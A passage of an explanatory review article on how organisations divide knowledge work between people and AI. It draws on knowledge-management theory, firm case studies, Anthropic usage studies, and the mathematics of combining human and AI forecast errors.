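# Human–AI partnership in organisational knowledge management: opacity, complementarity and judgement

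## What is knowledge management, and what would a partnership with AI in it be?

Knowledge management is the way an organisation creates, stores, retrieves, shares and applies what its people know. It matters most in work whose main input and output are expert knowledge, such as medical diagnosis, financial analysis, consulting or law. This is called knowledge work, after the "knowledge workers" whom the management writer Peter Drucker described in the 1950s. As Hansen, Nohria and Tierney (1999) point out in *What's Your Strategy for Managing Knowledge?*, craftsmen taught apprentices and owners of family firms passed their commercial wisdom to their children for centuries. Chief executives began to speak of managing knowledge only in the 1990s, when networked computers made it easy to write knowledge down and send it around a company.

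Firms had practical reasons to manage knowledge. Alavi and Leidner (2001), in *Knowledge Management and Knowledge Management Systems*, cite a KPMG survey of European firms in which almost half had suffered a significant setback from losing key staff, and 13% had lost income because a single employee left. In another survey they cite, most organisations believed that much of the knowledge they needed already existed inside them, but they had difficulty finding and using it.

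### Four processes and one set of project files

Alavi and Leidner divide knowledge management into four processes, and later writers on AI have kept the division. Creation means developing new knowledge or replacing what the organisation knew before. Storage and retrieval keep that knowledge findable. Organisations forget as well as learn, so they need a memory made up of documents, databases, procedures and people. Sharing, which Alavi and Leidner call transfer, moves knowledge to where someone needs it. Application means using knowledge in a decision or piece of work. On the theory of the firm that Alavi and Leidner follow, competitive advantage comes from applying knowledge rather than holding it.

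A case that Hansen and colleagues describe at the consulting firm Ernst & Young illustrates all four. Randall Love, a partner in Los Angeles, was preparing a bid for a large industrial manufacturer that wanted an enterprise resource planning system, the software that runs a company's orders, stock and accounts together. He had led such projects in other industries but never in this one. Other Ernst & Young teams had, and they had created presentations, technical specifications, training materials and estimates of client savings. Staff removed client-sensitive details from this material and stored the reusable pieces in an electronic repository, which a centre of 250 people managed. Love searched the repository, and the earlier teams' knowledge reached him without a conversation. He applied it to estimate his own client's likely savings, and he closed the sale in two months, where four to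 six was typical. His team then reused the specifications and programming documents, which Hansen and colleagues estimate saved a full year of work. They describe no comparable bid prepared without the repository, so the case is more useful for illustrating the sequence than for measuring the benefit.

Other firms shared knowledge in a different way. Marcia Blenko, a partner in the London office of Bain, had to find a growth strategy for a large British financial institution, a problem with no ready answer in anyone's files. She left voice mails for partners she knew, looked up more names in Bain's "people finder" database, and ended up with nine partners and several managers who had done similar work. She met some of them in Europe, spoke to others by video from Singapore and Sydney, and flew to Boston for a meeting. Her team consulted these colleagues regularly for four months. Hansen and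 colleagues call Ernst & Young's approach codification and Bain's personalisation, and they advise a firm to build on one and use the other only in support. (Tierney was Bain's managing director at the time.)

### What people can and cannot write down

Love's files and Blenko's phone calls carried different kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down and passed on as text, rules or data, as in a product manual. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and cannot be fully put into words, like a salesperson's sense of whether a particular customer responds to flattery or to plain speaking. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it with the remark that "we know more than we can tell". The Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka built on this idea to explain how companies innovate by converting knowledge in four ways. Socialisation passes tacit knowledge from person to person,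 as when an apprentice works beside a master. Externalisation puts tacit knowledge into explicit form, such as a note of lessons learned. Combination makes new explicit knowledge from existing explicit knowledge, as a literature survey does. Internalisation turns explicit knowledge into tacit knowledge, as when someone practises a written procedure until it becomes second nature. In Nonaka's account, these conversions repeat in a spiral that carries knowledge from individuals to groups and then to the whole organisation.

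Tacit and explicit knowledge also depend on each other. Alavi and Leidner argue that a reader needs tacit background to make sense of a document, so two people who share little of it need far more context before a written record is useful. Love could work from other teams' files partly because he had run similar projects himself. The need for shared background was one obstacle for early knowledge management software, and the labour of writing everything down was another. Uchihira (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI*, recalls that twentieth-century AI systems needed knowledge as logical expressions or if-then rules, which took enormous effort to prepare, and that even then users often failed to retrieve what they needed. Few of those systems saw practical use.

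### Automation, augmentation, complementarity and opacity

The first distinction in using AI for this work is whether a person still handles each case. In automation, the AI does the task without a person working on each case. For example, software files every finished project report under the right heading, and nobody checks each one. In augmentation, the AI assists a person who still does or decides the task. For example, it finds ten old reports and the partner picks the two that fit.

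Complementarity means that the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. This is a harder standard than improvement over the unaided person, which only compares a person's performance with and without AI help. How researchers measure each standard greatly affects their conclusions.

Opacity means that the user cannot find out why the AI gave a particular result. The causes range from trade secrecy to the nature of the models themselves, but the effect on the user is the same.

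### The partnership thesis of 2023

Jarrahi, Askay and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and knowledge management*, examined what AI could contribute to each of the four processes. Their general conclusion was that AI would help most by augmenting people, with each side making up for what the other lacks. *How artificial intelligence can support knowledge management in organizations*, a summary in the practitioner magazine RealKM, describes the roles they proposed.

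In knowledge creation, AI was proposed as a way to find unnoticed patterns in an organisation's data, for instance by forecasting which sales were likely to succeed or spotting inefficiencies in customer records. Alavi and Leidner had already listed data mining as a tool for knowledge creation in 2001, so AI mostly offered a more powerful way of doing this. The proposals for storage and retrieval came closer to replacing existing labour. AI would collect, classify and summarise explicit knowledge, such as the legal precedents relevant to a new case or scattered notes about a technical fault, which is much of what Ernst & Young had employed its 250 people to do.

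For sharing, Jarrahi and colleagues imagined something like Blenko's search. AI could put people in the organisation who were dealing with the same problem in touch, using a kind of knowledge they call know-who. It could also show managers where information was getting stuck between departments. In application, AI would find and prepare material when people needed it, and they would reach it through chatbots and voice assistants. Employees can also ask a machine naive questions without fear of reprisal or embarrassment. Each worker might also have a personal assistant that filtered incoming information and improved with the worker's feedback.

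Alavi and Leidner were more guarded when they returned to their original framework with Mousavi. *A Knowledge Management Perspective of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alavi, Leidner and Mousavi, 2024) identifies risks in each of its four processes. AI that helps create knowledge may also introduce bias and reduce contact between colleagues, which could leave junior staff on the margins. Easy retrieval raises the question of how to balance people's tacit knowledge against the explicit text that AI produces. The paper also raises concerns about excessive dependence on AI and leaks of sensitive information when knowledge is shared, and about misused knowledge and intellectual property when it is applied.

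Jarrahi and colleagues divided work between AI and people mainly by distinguishing specialised from general intelligence. An AI system could sense its surroundings, learn from experience and open up possibilities for action, but only within a particular kind of task. General intelligence, in their view, remained human. Strategic decisions needed it because they call on foresight, social and emotional intelligence, imagination, curiosity and self-reflection, which is the awareness of where one's own knowledge is strong and where it is weak. They treated judgement as a profoundly human capability. They also left the transfer of tacit knowledge to people because, they argued, earlier attempts to make it explicit and pass it on through technology had failed.

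Jarrahi and colleagues also distinguish know-what and know-how from know-why. In Alavi and Leidner's medical example, know-what (they write "know-about") is knowing which drug suits an illness, know-how is knowing how to administer it, and know-why is understanding why it works. Older software applied rules that people had written, so anyone with access could look up the rule behind a result. AI systems now develop know-what and know-how from data and improve as new data arrive, but this self-learning makes their inferences difficult or impossible to explain. The system becomes a black box, and people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. This is most serious in medicine and law, where practitioners have a duty to explain how they reached a recommendation. People therefore have to supply the know-why, which Jarrahi and colleagues see as useful for justifying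 decisions, training new experts and winning support inside the organisation.

This part of the thesis uses "know-why" for two things. In the drug example, it means why the drug works. With a black box, the missing know-why is why the system recommended this drug for this patient. A physician's expertise can fill the gap in justification by supplying the pharmacology, but it does not show what in the patient's record produced the recommendation. Her note in the file may therefore be sound medicine and have no connection with how the result arose. An explanation displayed by the system may not reflect the actual process either, since an explanation is anything the user sees as the reason for a result.

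People also do not always need to know why an AI's suggestion works. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) argue in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* that AI now holds tacit knowledge of its own, in the sense that a model learns relationships that nobody can state as rules. Their example is the food company NotCo, whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based recipes that imitate animal products. An early milk recipe contained dill and came out green. A later search led to pineapple and cabbage, a combination that NotCo sold across the United States from 2020. The team found it before anyone could fully explain it, because the chefs made and tasted each recipe and fed their judgements back into the system as data. Where a result is easy to test, a trial can replace an explanation, but a legal opinion or a decision to close a factory cannot be tested in this way.

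The NotCo case also casts doubt on the claim that tacit knowledge passes only between people, since Chatterji and colleagues argue that the chefs' repeated ratings transferred part of their trained palate to the model. Their evidence is a single success story assembled from press reports, patents and company announcements. Chatterji is also chief economist of OpenAI, though the company did not support the paper. Uchihira's position is closer to Jarrahi's. He thinks generative AI can gather the fragments of knowledge that skilled workers leave in voice messages and photographs, but that people must still connect those fragments to their own experience, preferably together in workshops. He has built part of a system based on this idea, but it has not yet been evaluated.

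Jarrahi and colleagues thought firms would have to work to create the partnership. They wanted firms to train "knowledge scientists", who would prepare data for AI systems and articulate at least some of the know-why, and to appoint AI champions, who would present the technology as a help to staff. They also saw a place for automation, which could take over monotonous work and free people for tasks in which AI assists them. They called for constant auditing by human supervisors and warned against trusting too much in what the machine has learned. Accepting wrong AI advice because of such trust is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

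### Which of these claims can be tested

The article's publisher identifier dates from March 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its claims predate the general use of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little step-by-step instruction. McKinsey is an example of what has changed since. Hansen and colleagues had placed it with Bain among the firms that shared knowledge from person to person. McKinsey (2023) wrote that finding past documents and the right experts at the start of a project typically took even senior colleagues two weeks. The firm first used Lilli, its internal AI platform, to speed up that search, much as Jarrahi and colleagues had imagined AI helping with retrieval and know-who. By June 2025 staff were using Lilli's agents to make slides from simple prompts and were drafting proposals on the platform, and Bloomberg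 Law's *McKinsey Leans On AI to Make PowerPoints, Draft Proposals* (2025) reported that Lilli could take over at least some tasks that junior employees usually perform. According to the company's own figures in Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part of Their Work*, three-quarters of employees had adopted Lilli, but these figures do not measure the quality of the work.

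A platform that searches, summarises, drafts and adjusts the tone of a report does not fit the description of specialised intelligence. Whether the division between specialised and general intelligence still holds depends on what general intelligence means. If it means whatever people have and machines lack, no result could count against the division. If it means particular abilities, such as forecasting or drawing up a strategy, researchers can test the division by giving people and AI the same task and comparing the results.

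Jarrahi's claim about augmentation is a forecast that later events can contradict. The Kenan Institute's *Harvard Business Review: What Will Working With AI Really Require?* reports his and his co-authors' forecast that, across most tasks that depend on expert knowledge, AI is more likely to assist workers than to leave them "automated out of a job". Employment records and logs of how people use AI are direct evidence for or against it. The claim that people and AI have complementary strengths can also be tested, by scoring people alone, AI alone and both together on cases with known answers.

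The view that tacit knowledge moves only between people would be less plausible if newcomers who learned from an AI trained on experts' work came to perform as well as those who learned beside the experts. For know-why, an experimenter can plant errors in the AI's recommendations and see whether people who can examine the reasons behind the recommendations catch more of the errors than people who see only the answers.

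Judgement is the hardest case, because some of what Jarrahi and colleagues reserve for people consists of judgement calls, decisions with more than one defensible answer that no later fact shows to be right or wrong. Blenko's choice of a growth strategy was partly a decision of this kind. The claim that people make such calls better than machines cannot be tested directly, since there are no correct answers to score them against. An experimenter can observe whether people still make these calls themselves once they have seen an AI's preference.

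## How do organisations divide knowledge work between people and AI?

An organisation that brings AI into knowledge work has to decide which parts of a job to give to the AI and which to leave to its staff. Most firms use one or more of four arrangements.

An AI may handle a whole task. UBS, the Swiss bank, introduced software that reads clients' requests for fund transfers and carries them out, work that used to take an investment banker 45 minutes per request. In other cases the AI advises and a person decides. At JP Morgan Chase, a system assesses job applicants and suggests candidates, and human resources managers choose among them. A person and an AI may also take different subtasks. At the fragrance company Symrise, a master perfumer states a customer's requirements and software searches for formulas that fit them. The perfumer then selects a formula, because the software cannot smell.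 All three cases appear in a review essay by Raisch and Krakowski (2021), *Artificial Intelligence and Management*.

More recently, people have begun to set a goal and let an AI agent carry it out. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a program that monitors filtration rates, and learned from Claude that the programming language was called Python. The story comes from Anthropic's interviews with its customers, which the Chinese business news site 虎嗅 summarised in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). The inspector can compare the program's readings with the filter itself but cannot check the code.

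The boundaries between these arrangements depend on how much work one counts as a single task. JP Morgan has automated the assessment of applicants, but if the task is hiring, the system only advises, because managers choose among the candidates it suggests. Even then, the system in effect rejects the applicants it does not suggest.

### Why a firm cannot simply choose augmentation

Three widely read business books advised managers to prefer augmentation to automation, one in the words "don't automate, augment". Raisch and Krakowski start from these books and agree that a firm must choose between the two for a given task at a given time. But they argue that the choice does not last, because each approach creates the conditions for the other.

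When experts can state the rules of a task, such as processing expense claims, programmers can write those rules into software and nobody needs to stay involved. In most managerial tasks, much of what the experts know is tacit, so the firm has to begin with augmentation. Experts give the machine past cases with known outcomes, the machine derives a model from them, and the experts remove accidental correlations. They repeat this until the model is reliable enough to run without them. JP Morgan's experienced managers spent a year finding predictors of job performance and discarding those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable before the bank automated the assessment. Symrise's perfumers spent two years on a similar process, working from a database of 1.7 million fragrances, before the company automated the search for ideas.

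Automation can also lead back to augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski expect bankers to need advanced data-science skills, which did not feature in the employee records used to train JP Morgan's model. As the job changes, the model's predictions get worse and the experts have to return to rework it. Automating one task also changes related tasks. Once Symrise's software generated the ideas, perfumers had to enter each customer's objectives in a form it could use and adjust them after seeing the results. They then refined the dosages of the chosen formula with the machine, sometimes through hundreds of rounds.

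Raisch and Krakowski argue that a firm gets into trouble if it favours either automation or augmentation. If it only automates, its experts leave or lose their skills, and nobody is left who can change the process when conditions shift. If it only augments, it pays for continual human involvement, people pass their biases on to the machine, and managers may respond to failure by investing still more. Raisch and Krakowski recommend moving deliberately between the two and keeping a person responsible for the whole process. UBS came close to this when its bankers used the time saved on fund transfers to develop trading strategies with a second AI tool.

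The mechanism is plausible and the cases fit it, but they come from published accounts of successful projects, with no comparison firm. Unilever, for example, automated the first assessment of applicants and kept people for the final selection. It reported that the ethnic and gender diversity of new hires rose by 16% and that it saved 70,000 person-days of interviewing, which cut annual costs by £1 million. If it saved all those days in one year, a day of interviewing cost the company only about £14, so the number of days or the cost saving needs explaining.

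Raisch and Krakowski expected the cycle to continue partly because a machine could do only the task it was trained for, and Jarrahi and colleagues similarly reserved general intelligence for people. That reason is now weaker, because Claude and similar models move between tasks without retraining. A firm may therefore be able to repair a failing process with far less expert time than JP Morgan spent. Two of Raisch and Krakowski's other reasons remain stronger, because people still have to set the system's objective and someone has to take responsibility for what it does.

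### Three patterns in companies that use Claude

The most detailed recent evidence on how firms divide the work comes from two studies by Anthropic, which sells the AI they describe. The company benefits if readers conclude that its product is valuable or that people are still needed.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including hedge funds, law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and publishers. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose these companies for range, not to represent the whole economy. The researchers describe three patterns: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation and reorganising around AI.

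In top-down automation, management picks a process and has a system built for it. Some companies built working tools but shelved them because employees objected, the new process spread the work unevenly, or nobody had made the supporting arrangements. One law firm returned to its old manual process after staff resisted, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's account of the study, *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026).

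In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI, as the chemical-plant inspector did. A former airport operations manager built vehicle-tracking software this way. Such people know the problem better than a software department would, but someone has to maintain what they build. The operations director of a large law firm planned a home-made recruitment dashboard but dropped the idea after working out the costs.

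Bottom-up use also causes problems for knowledge sharing. One executive discovered that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Their employer benefited when they applied their knowledge but lost the chance to spread it. Other employees shared too much. Interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender may spend seconds on a message that takes a colleague ten minutes or more to decipher. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), written by a university working group on generative AI and partly funded by Google, also separates top-down from bottom-up adoption. It concludes that bottom-up tools give workers freedom but that the benefits vary so widely that they are hard to measure.

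Reorganising around AI means changing people's roles to fit what the AI can do. At one law firm, AI now drafts some documents, and junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgement. *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech summary of interviews with current Claude customers about nearly 300 uses of AI, reports that the successful uses required someone to change how the work was organised, while tools that fitted into existing routines mostly brought very little benefit. The causation may partly run the other way, since managers are more likely to reorganise around a tool that already shows promise. The interviews also exclude firms that tried Claude and gave it up.

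Little of this has involved replacing people directly. 虎嗅 reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies had laid people off after automating their jobs entirely. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs.

People's capacity to check what AI produces limits how organisations can divide work with it. This is easiest to see at Anthropic, which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied as an extreme case in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, employees built tools to monitor the agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". Agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays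 in Claude sessions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) objects that nobody has shown that keeping agents busy matters to the business. He also sees the study as illustrating an old lesson from safety research on control systems, that automation changes people's work and adds new kinds rather than simply reducing it.

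How much a person takes part also depends on how a company connects to the model. Companies that build Claude into their own software through Anthropic's programming interface mostly hand tasks over to it. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of these business uses as automation, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat service. These labels describe only the exchange with the model, so someone may still look at the result later.

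### Who decides when a person works with an agent

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers the cases in which a person takes part. It analyses about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People also used the tool for writing and data analysis, which made up about a fifth of sessions by the end of the period, twice their share at the start.

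In sessions with Claude, people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). These figures come from an AI classifier that listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. That number rose to about 16 when Claude also controlled the planning, and fell to about eight when the user kept control of the execution.

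The classifier also rated how well each user knew the subject of the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and then catch the case it mishandles. Claude did more in response to experts' instructions, which typically produced twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices' instructions.

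More expert users also succeeded more often. The researchers counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as a passed test. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. The difference was largest in troubled sessions, 19% of which novices abandoned without any code written, against 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject was enough for most purposes. Training in programming mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of sessions, and everyone else in 26%.

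These comparisons hold constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the broad occupation, but they have other weaknesses. The classifier rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who gives precise instructions and asks for tests will look more expert and also leave more evidence of success, whether or not the result is better. The researchers suspect a similar bias with managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any occupation but may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. The researchers could not see whether anyone later used the work. They also left out sessions that ran without a person, a substantial share of Claude Code's use, so the 70% figure covers only work where a person was present to plan.

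When hiring, managers at Anthropic have come to stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, according to Wilmers and colleagues. This is consistent with expertise helping in the sessions, because the expertise that helps there is an understanding of the problem, while the technical expertise that managers now value less is mainly the kind that an agent supplies.

### Does judgement stay with people?

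In their review of this literature, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) recommend that people move towards specifying what they want, verifying what the AI produces and overseeing the process. They concede that labour-market data barely show such a shift so far. In the coding sessions, people did most of the planning, which is consistent with this division of work but does not show whether they plan better than the AI would. Users may make the plans simply because the project is theirs.

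Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this for one kind of planning, the design of experiments in AI research. A "researcher", either a human expert or the model under test, described each experiment in words. The same coding agent in every run carried it out on a single graphics processor and reported the result, which the researcher used to choose the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. The human runs therefore divided the work as in a typical Claude Code session, with a person planning and an agent executing.

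Jaffe and Sherburn compared planners by how much processor time they needed to reach the same score. If the best expert used 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of processor time, had doubled every 14.6 months.

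So greater skill does not explain why people keep this kind of planning, at least where a task has a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn found the models weaker at interpreting results. The strongest experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the outcome varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run. The models also seemed to depend on the clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never faced the harder version, so 0.54 may understate how the model would compare with them.

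None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one that did not exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this apparent limit of the models gave people no advantage. More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to decide which problem was worth solving, and no expert planned with a model, so the results do not show whether experts and models would have done better together.

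A model that plans well on average may still fail too often to work without supervision. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and collected six answers to each question from 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and one of the smaller models scored 18.6%.

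If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The best models did better because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all models. This pattern is easier for an organisation to manage than random errors, since it can assign people to check the kinds of work where errors are concentrated, such as reading charts and images, and check the rest more lightly.

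However, the results do not show that people are more reliable, and a firm that adds a human checker to an automated process also adds the checker's errors. Individual people answered 90.8% of the first questions in each family correctly, which is below the best models on a single try. The test's design also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed and dropped every family whose first question fewer than three out of four people could solve. People answered each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

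Both benchmarks also score answers against a known result, which leaves out judgement calls such as Marcia Blenko's at Bain. Raisch and Krakowski argue that people should stay in charge of such decisions, whether or not they are better at them than AI, because only people can take responsibility. They also argue that people can take it only if they keep some involvement in the work and some control over it. Employees who would need half the week to read what their agents write cannot be closely involved in all of it, so a firm that wants them to answer for the results has to decide which parts they must still read.

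## When can a person and an AI together do better than either alone?

If a firm has someone check an AI's work to make the result more accurate, the check pays only if the person and the AI together make smaller errors than the AI makes alone. To compare them, researchers give each decision a loss, a number for how far it falls from the correct answer. It might be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, or the number of dollars by which a price estimate missed. The expected loss is the average over all the cases that could come up, and an experiment estimates it from a sample. Complementarity then has an exact definition:

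expected loss of the team < the smaller of the person's expected loss and the AI's expected loss

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, illustrate the definition with 25 imaginary cases. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only five, so the person is right on eight of the cases the AI misses. A team that always picked the right member's answer would make five errors. To make fewer, it would have to find answers that neither member proposed. For example, a radiologist may suspect a malignant tumour while the AI finds no cancer, and after comparing the reasons the radiologist may conclude that the tumour is benign.

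Real teams also introduce some errors. In the example, the team keeps three of the eight correct answers that only the person had and solves three of the five cases that both had wrong, but it gets two wrong that the AI had right. It makes nine errors, four fewer than the AI alone, so it achieves complementarity. With 14 errors, it would still have done better than the unaided person but worse than the AI alone.

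### Different information and different abilities

A person and an AI that always gave the same answers could gain nothing from working together. Hemmer and colleagues trace useful differences to two sources, information and ability. A radiologist and an AI may have different information, because the radiologist can talk to the patient while the AI may have only the scan. They may also differ in ability, and so process the same scan differently. The researchers tested each source in an experiment with participants recruited online.

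In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, then saw an AI's estimate and adjusted their own. The AI used the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. The AI's estimates were off by $163,080 on average. People working alone were off by $251,282 without the photograph and $200,510 with it. With AI help, those without the photograph were off by $160,095, which was not significantly better than the AI alone. Those with the photograph were off by $148,009, which was significantly better. So people who were clearly worse than the AI could still improve on it when they had relevant information that it lacked. However, the group with the photograph achieved only 45% of the improvement possible from using the better estimate for each house, whether the person's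 or the AI's.

The second experiment kept the information the same and varied the AI's abilities. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two AI models. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one model partly on people's answers, so that it would tend to be right on images that people found hard. They chose the 15 images so that the two models would be equally accurate, and each model was wrong on four. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time, teams with the ordinary model 24.7%, and teams with the complementary model 14.6%. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%, so a firm choosing by accuracy alone would have bought the ordinary model, which helped people less in the experiment.

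Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list further differences between people and machine learning (ML) models. Some are in the actions each can take. Software that screens reports of child maltreatment may only recommend for or against an investigation, while a human screener can telephone someone to find out more. Others are in their goals. A credit model predicts default, but a banker may also want to keep the client. Whether the team has done better then depends on whose goal defines the loss, so the parties have to settle that before anyone can measure complementarity.

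Parts of the list are out of date. Rastogi and colleagues counted consistency as a strength of machines because a standard ML model gives the same output for the same input. Large language models often do not, which is why Kelly and colleagues asked a model each of their questions several times.

### Routing a case or combining two views of it

Rastogi and colleagues describe the team's decision on each case as a weighted average of the person's answer and the AI's, with weights that add up to 1. If every weight is 0 or 1, the team is routing, sending each case to whichever party is expected to do better on it. A firm is routing if it lets an AI process text but gives charts to its staff because the AI's errors are concentrated in images. If the weights lie in between, the team is combining both answers to the same case, as the house-price participants did when they adjusted the AI's estimate.

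Two measures distinguish these approaches. Across-instance complementarity is the variance across cases of the weight given to the person's answer, and within-instance complementarity measures how evenly the person and the AI share the weight in each case. If the person decides two of four cases and the AI decides the other two, the across-instance measure is 0.25, its maximum, and the within-instance measure is 0. If the person's answer instead gets a weight of 0.3 in all four cases, the across-instance measure is 0 and the within-instance measure is 0.84.

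Rastogi and colleagues simulated a task to find out when to combine a person's and an AI's answers and when to route each case to one of them. The outcome depended on ten features. The simulated person and AI each learned from the features available to them, and the researchers varied how many features the two shared. When the two shared none, the best weights mostly combined both answers on each case. When they shared eight, the best weights came closer to routing. The researchers calculated these weights from cases whose outcomes they knew, so the results are an upper limit that no working team could expect to reach. In practice, routing requires a way to tell beforehand who will be better on a case, and combining requires a way to choose the weights.

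### A worked example with two estimates

Suppose a consulting partner and an AI each estimate how many weeks a project will take. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The variance of their errors (the average squared error) is 4 for the partner and 1 for the AI, so the standard deviations are 2 weeks and 1 week. Suppose also that their errors are uncorrelated, so the partner's error doesn't help predict the AI's.

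Suppose an AI's estimates have an error variance of 1, a human partner's have an error variance of 4, and their errors are uncorrelated. If the team gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and the partner's 0.2, its error variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than either's alone. The partner is much less accurate, but her errors partly cancel the AI's. Equal weights give 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the AI alone. The team beats the AI only if the partner's weight is between 0 and 0.4.

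The economists Bates and Granger solved the general problem for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate the result. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, *p* the person's, *r* the correlation between them, and *w* the weight on the AI. The variance of the team's error is

w²a² + (1 − w)²p² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·p

and the weight that makes it smallest is

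w = (p² − r·a·p) / (a² + p² − 2r·a·p)

The person's weight is 1 − w, which equals (a² − r·a·p) / (a² + p² − 2r·a·p). The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The person's weight is therefore positive only if a² > r·a·p, which simplifies to r < a/p. If the AI is the better estimator, the person should get some weight only when the correlation is below the ratio of the AI's standard deviation to the person's. If the person is better, the same rule applies with the roles reversed.

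In the example the ratio is 1/2, so the gain disappears at a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what happens on either side of that point. The AI alone has a variance of 1 throughout.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the partner | Team variance, best weights | Team variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
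| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The variance falls again in the last row because, at a correlation of 0.8, the two usually miss in the same direction and the partner misses by more. If she says 110 weeks and the AI says 104, both are probably too high, and the formula gives 102. The team would be giving her estimate a negative weight and moving away from it, which a partner who makes the final decision is unlikely to do to her own opinion. Weights in this region are also unstable, because a small mistake in estimating the correlation or the variances changes them a lot, as Radchenko and colleagues show. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero for this reason, although Radchenko and colleagues found that allowing some negative weight improved combined forecasts from a European Central Bank survey.

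*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this research, explains that in theory the best combination never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast. In practice, a team has to estimate the weights from past results, and forecasters have long found that a simple average often beats the estimated "optimal" weights. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that estimation error can explain this only if the possible gain from optimal weights is small. The gain is small when the parties are about equally good, because the optimal weights are then about equal. It is not small in the partner's case, where the AI's variance is a quarter of hers and averaging makes the result worse.

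### When a person counts the same evidence twice

A person who combines her own view with an AI's rarely knows how correlated their errors are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if she assumes they are uncorrelated.

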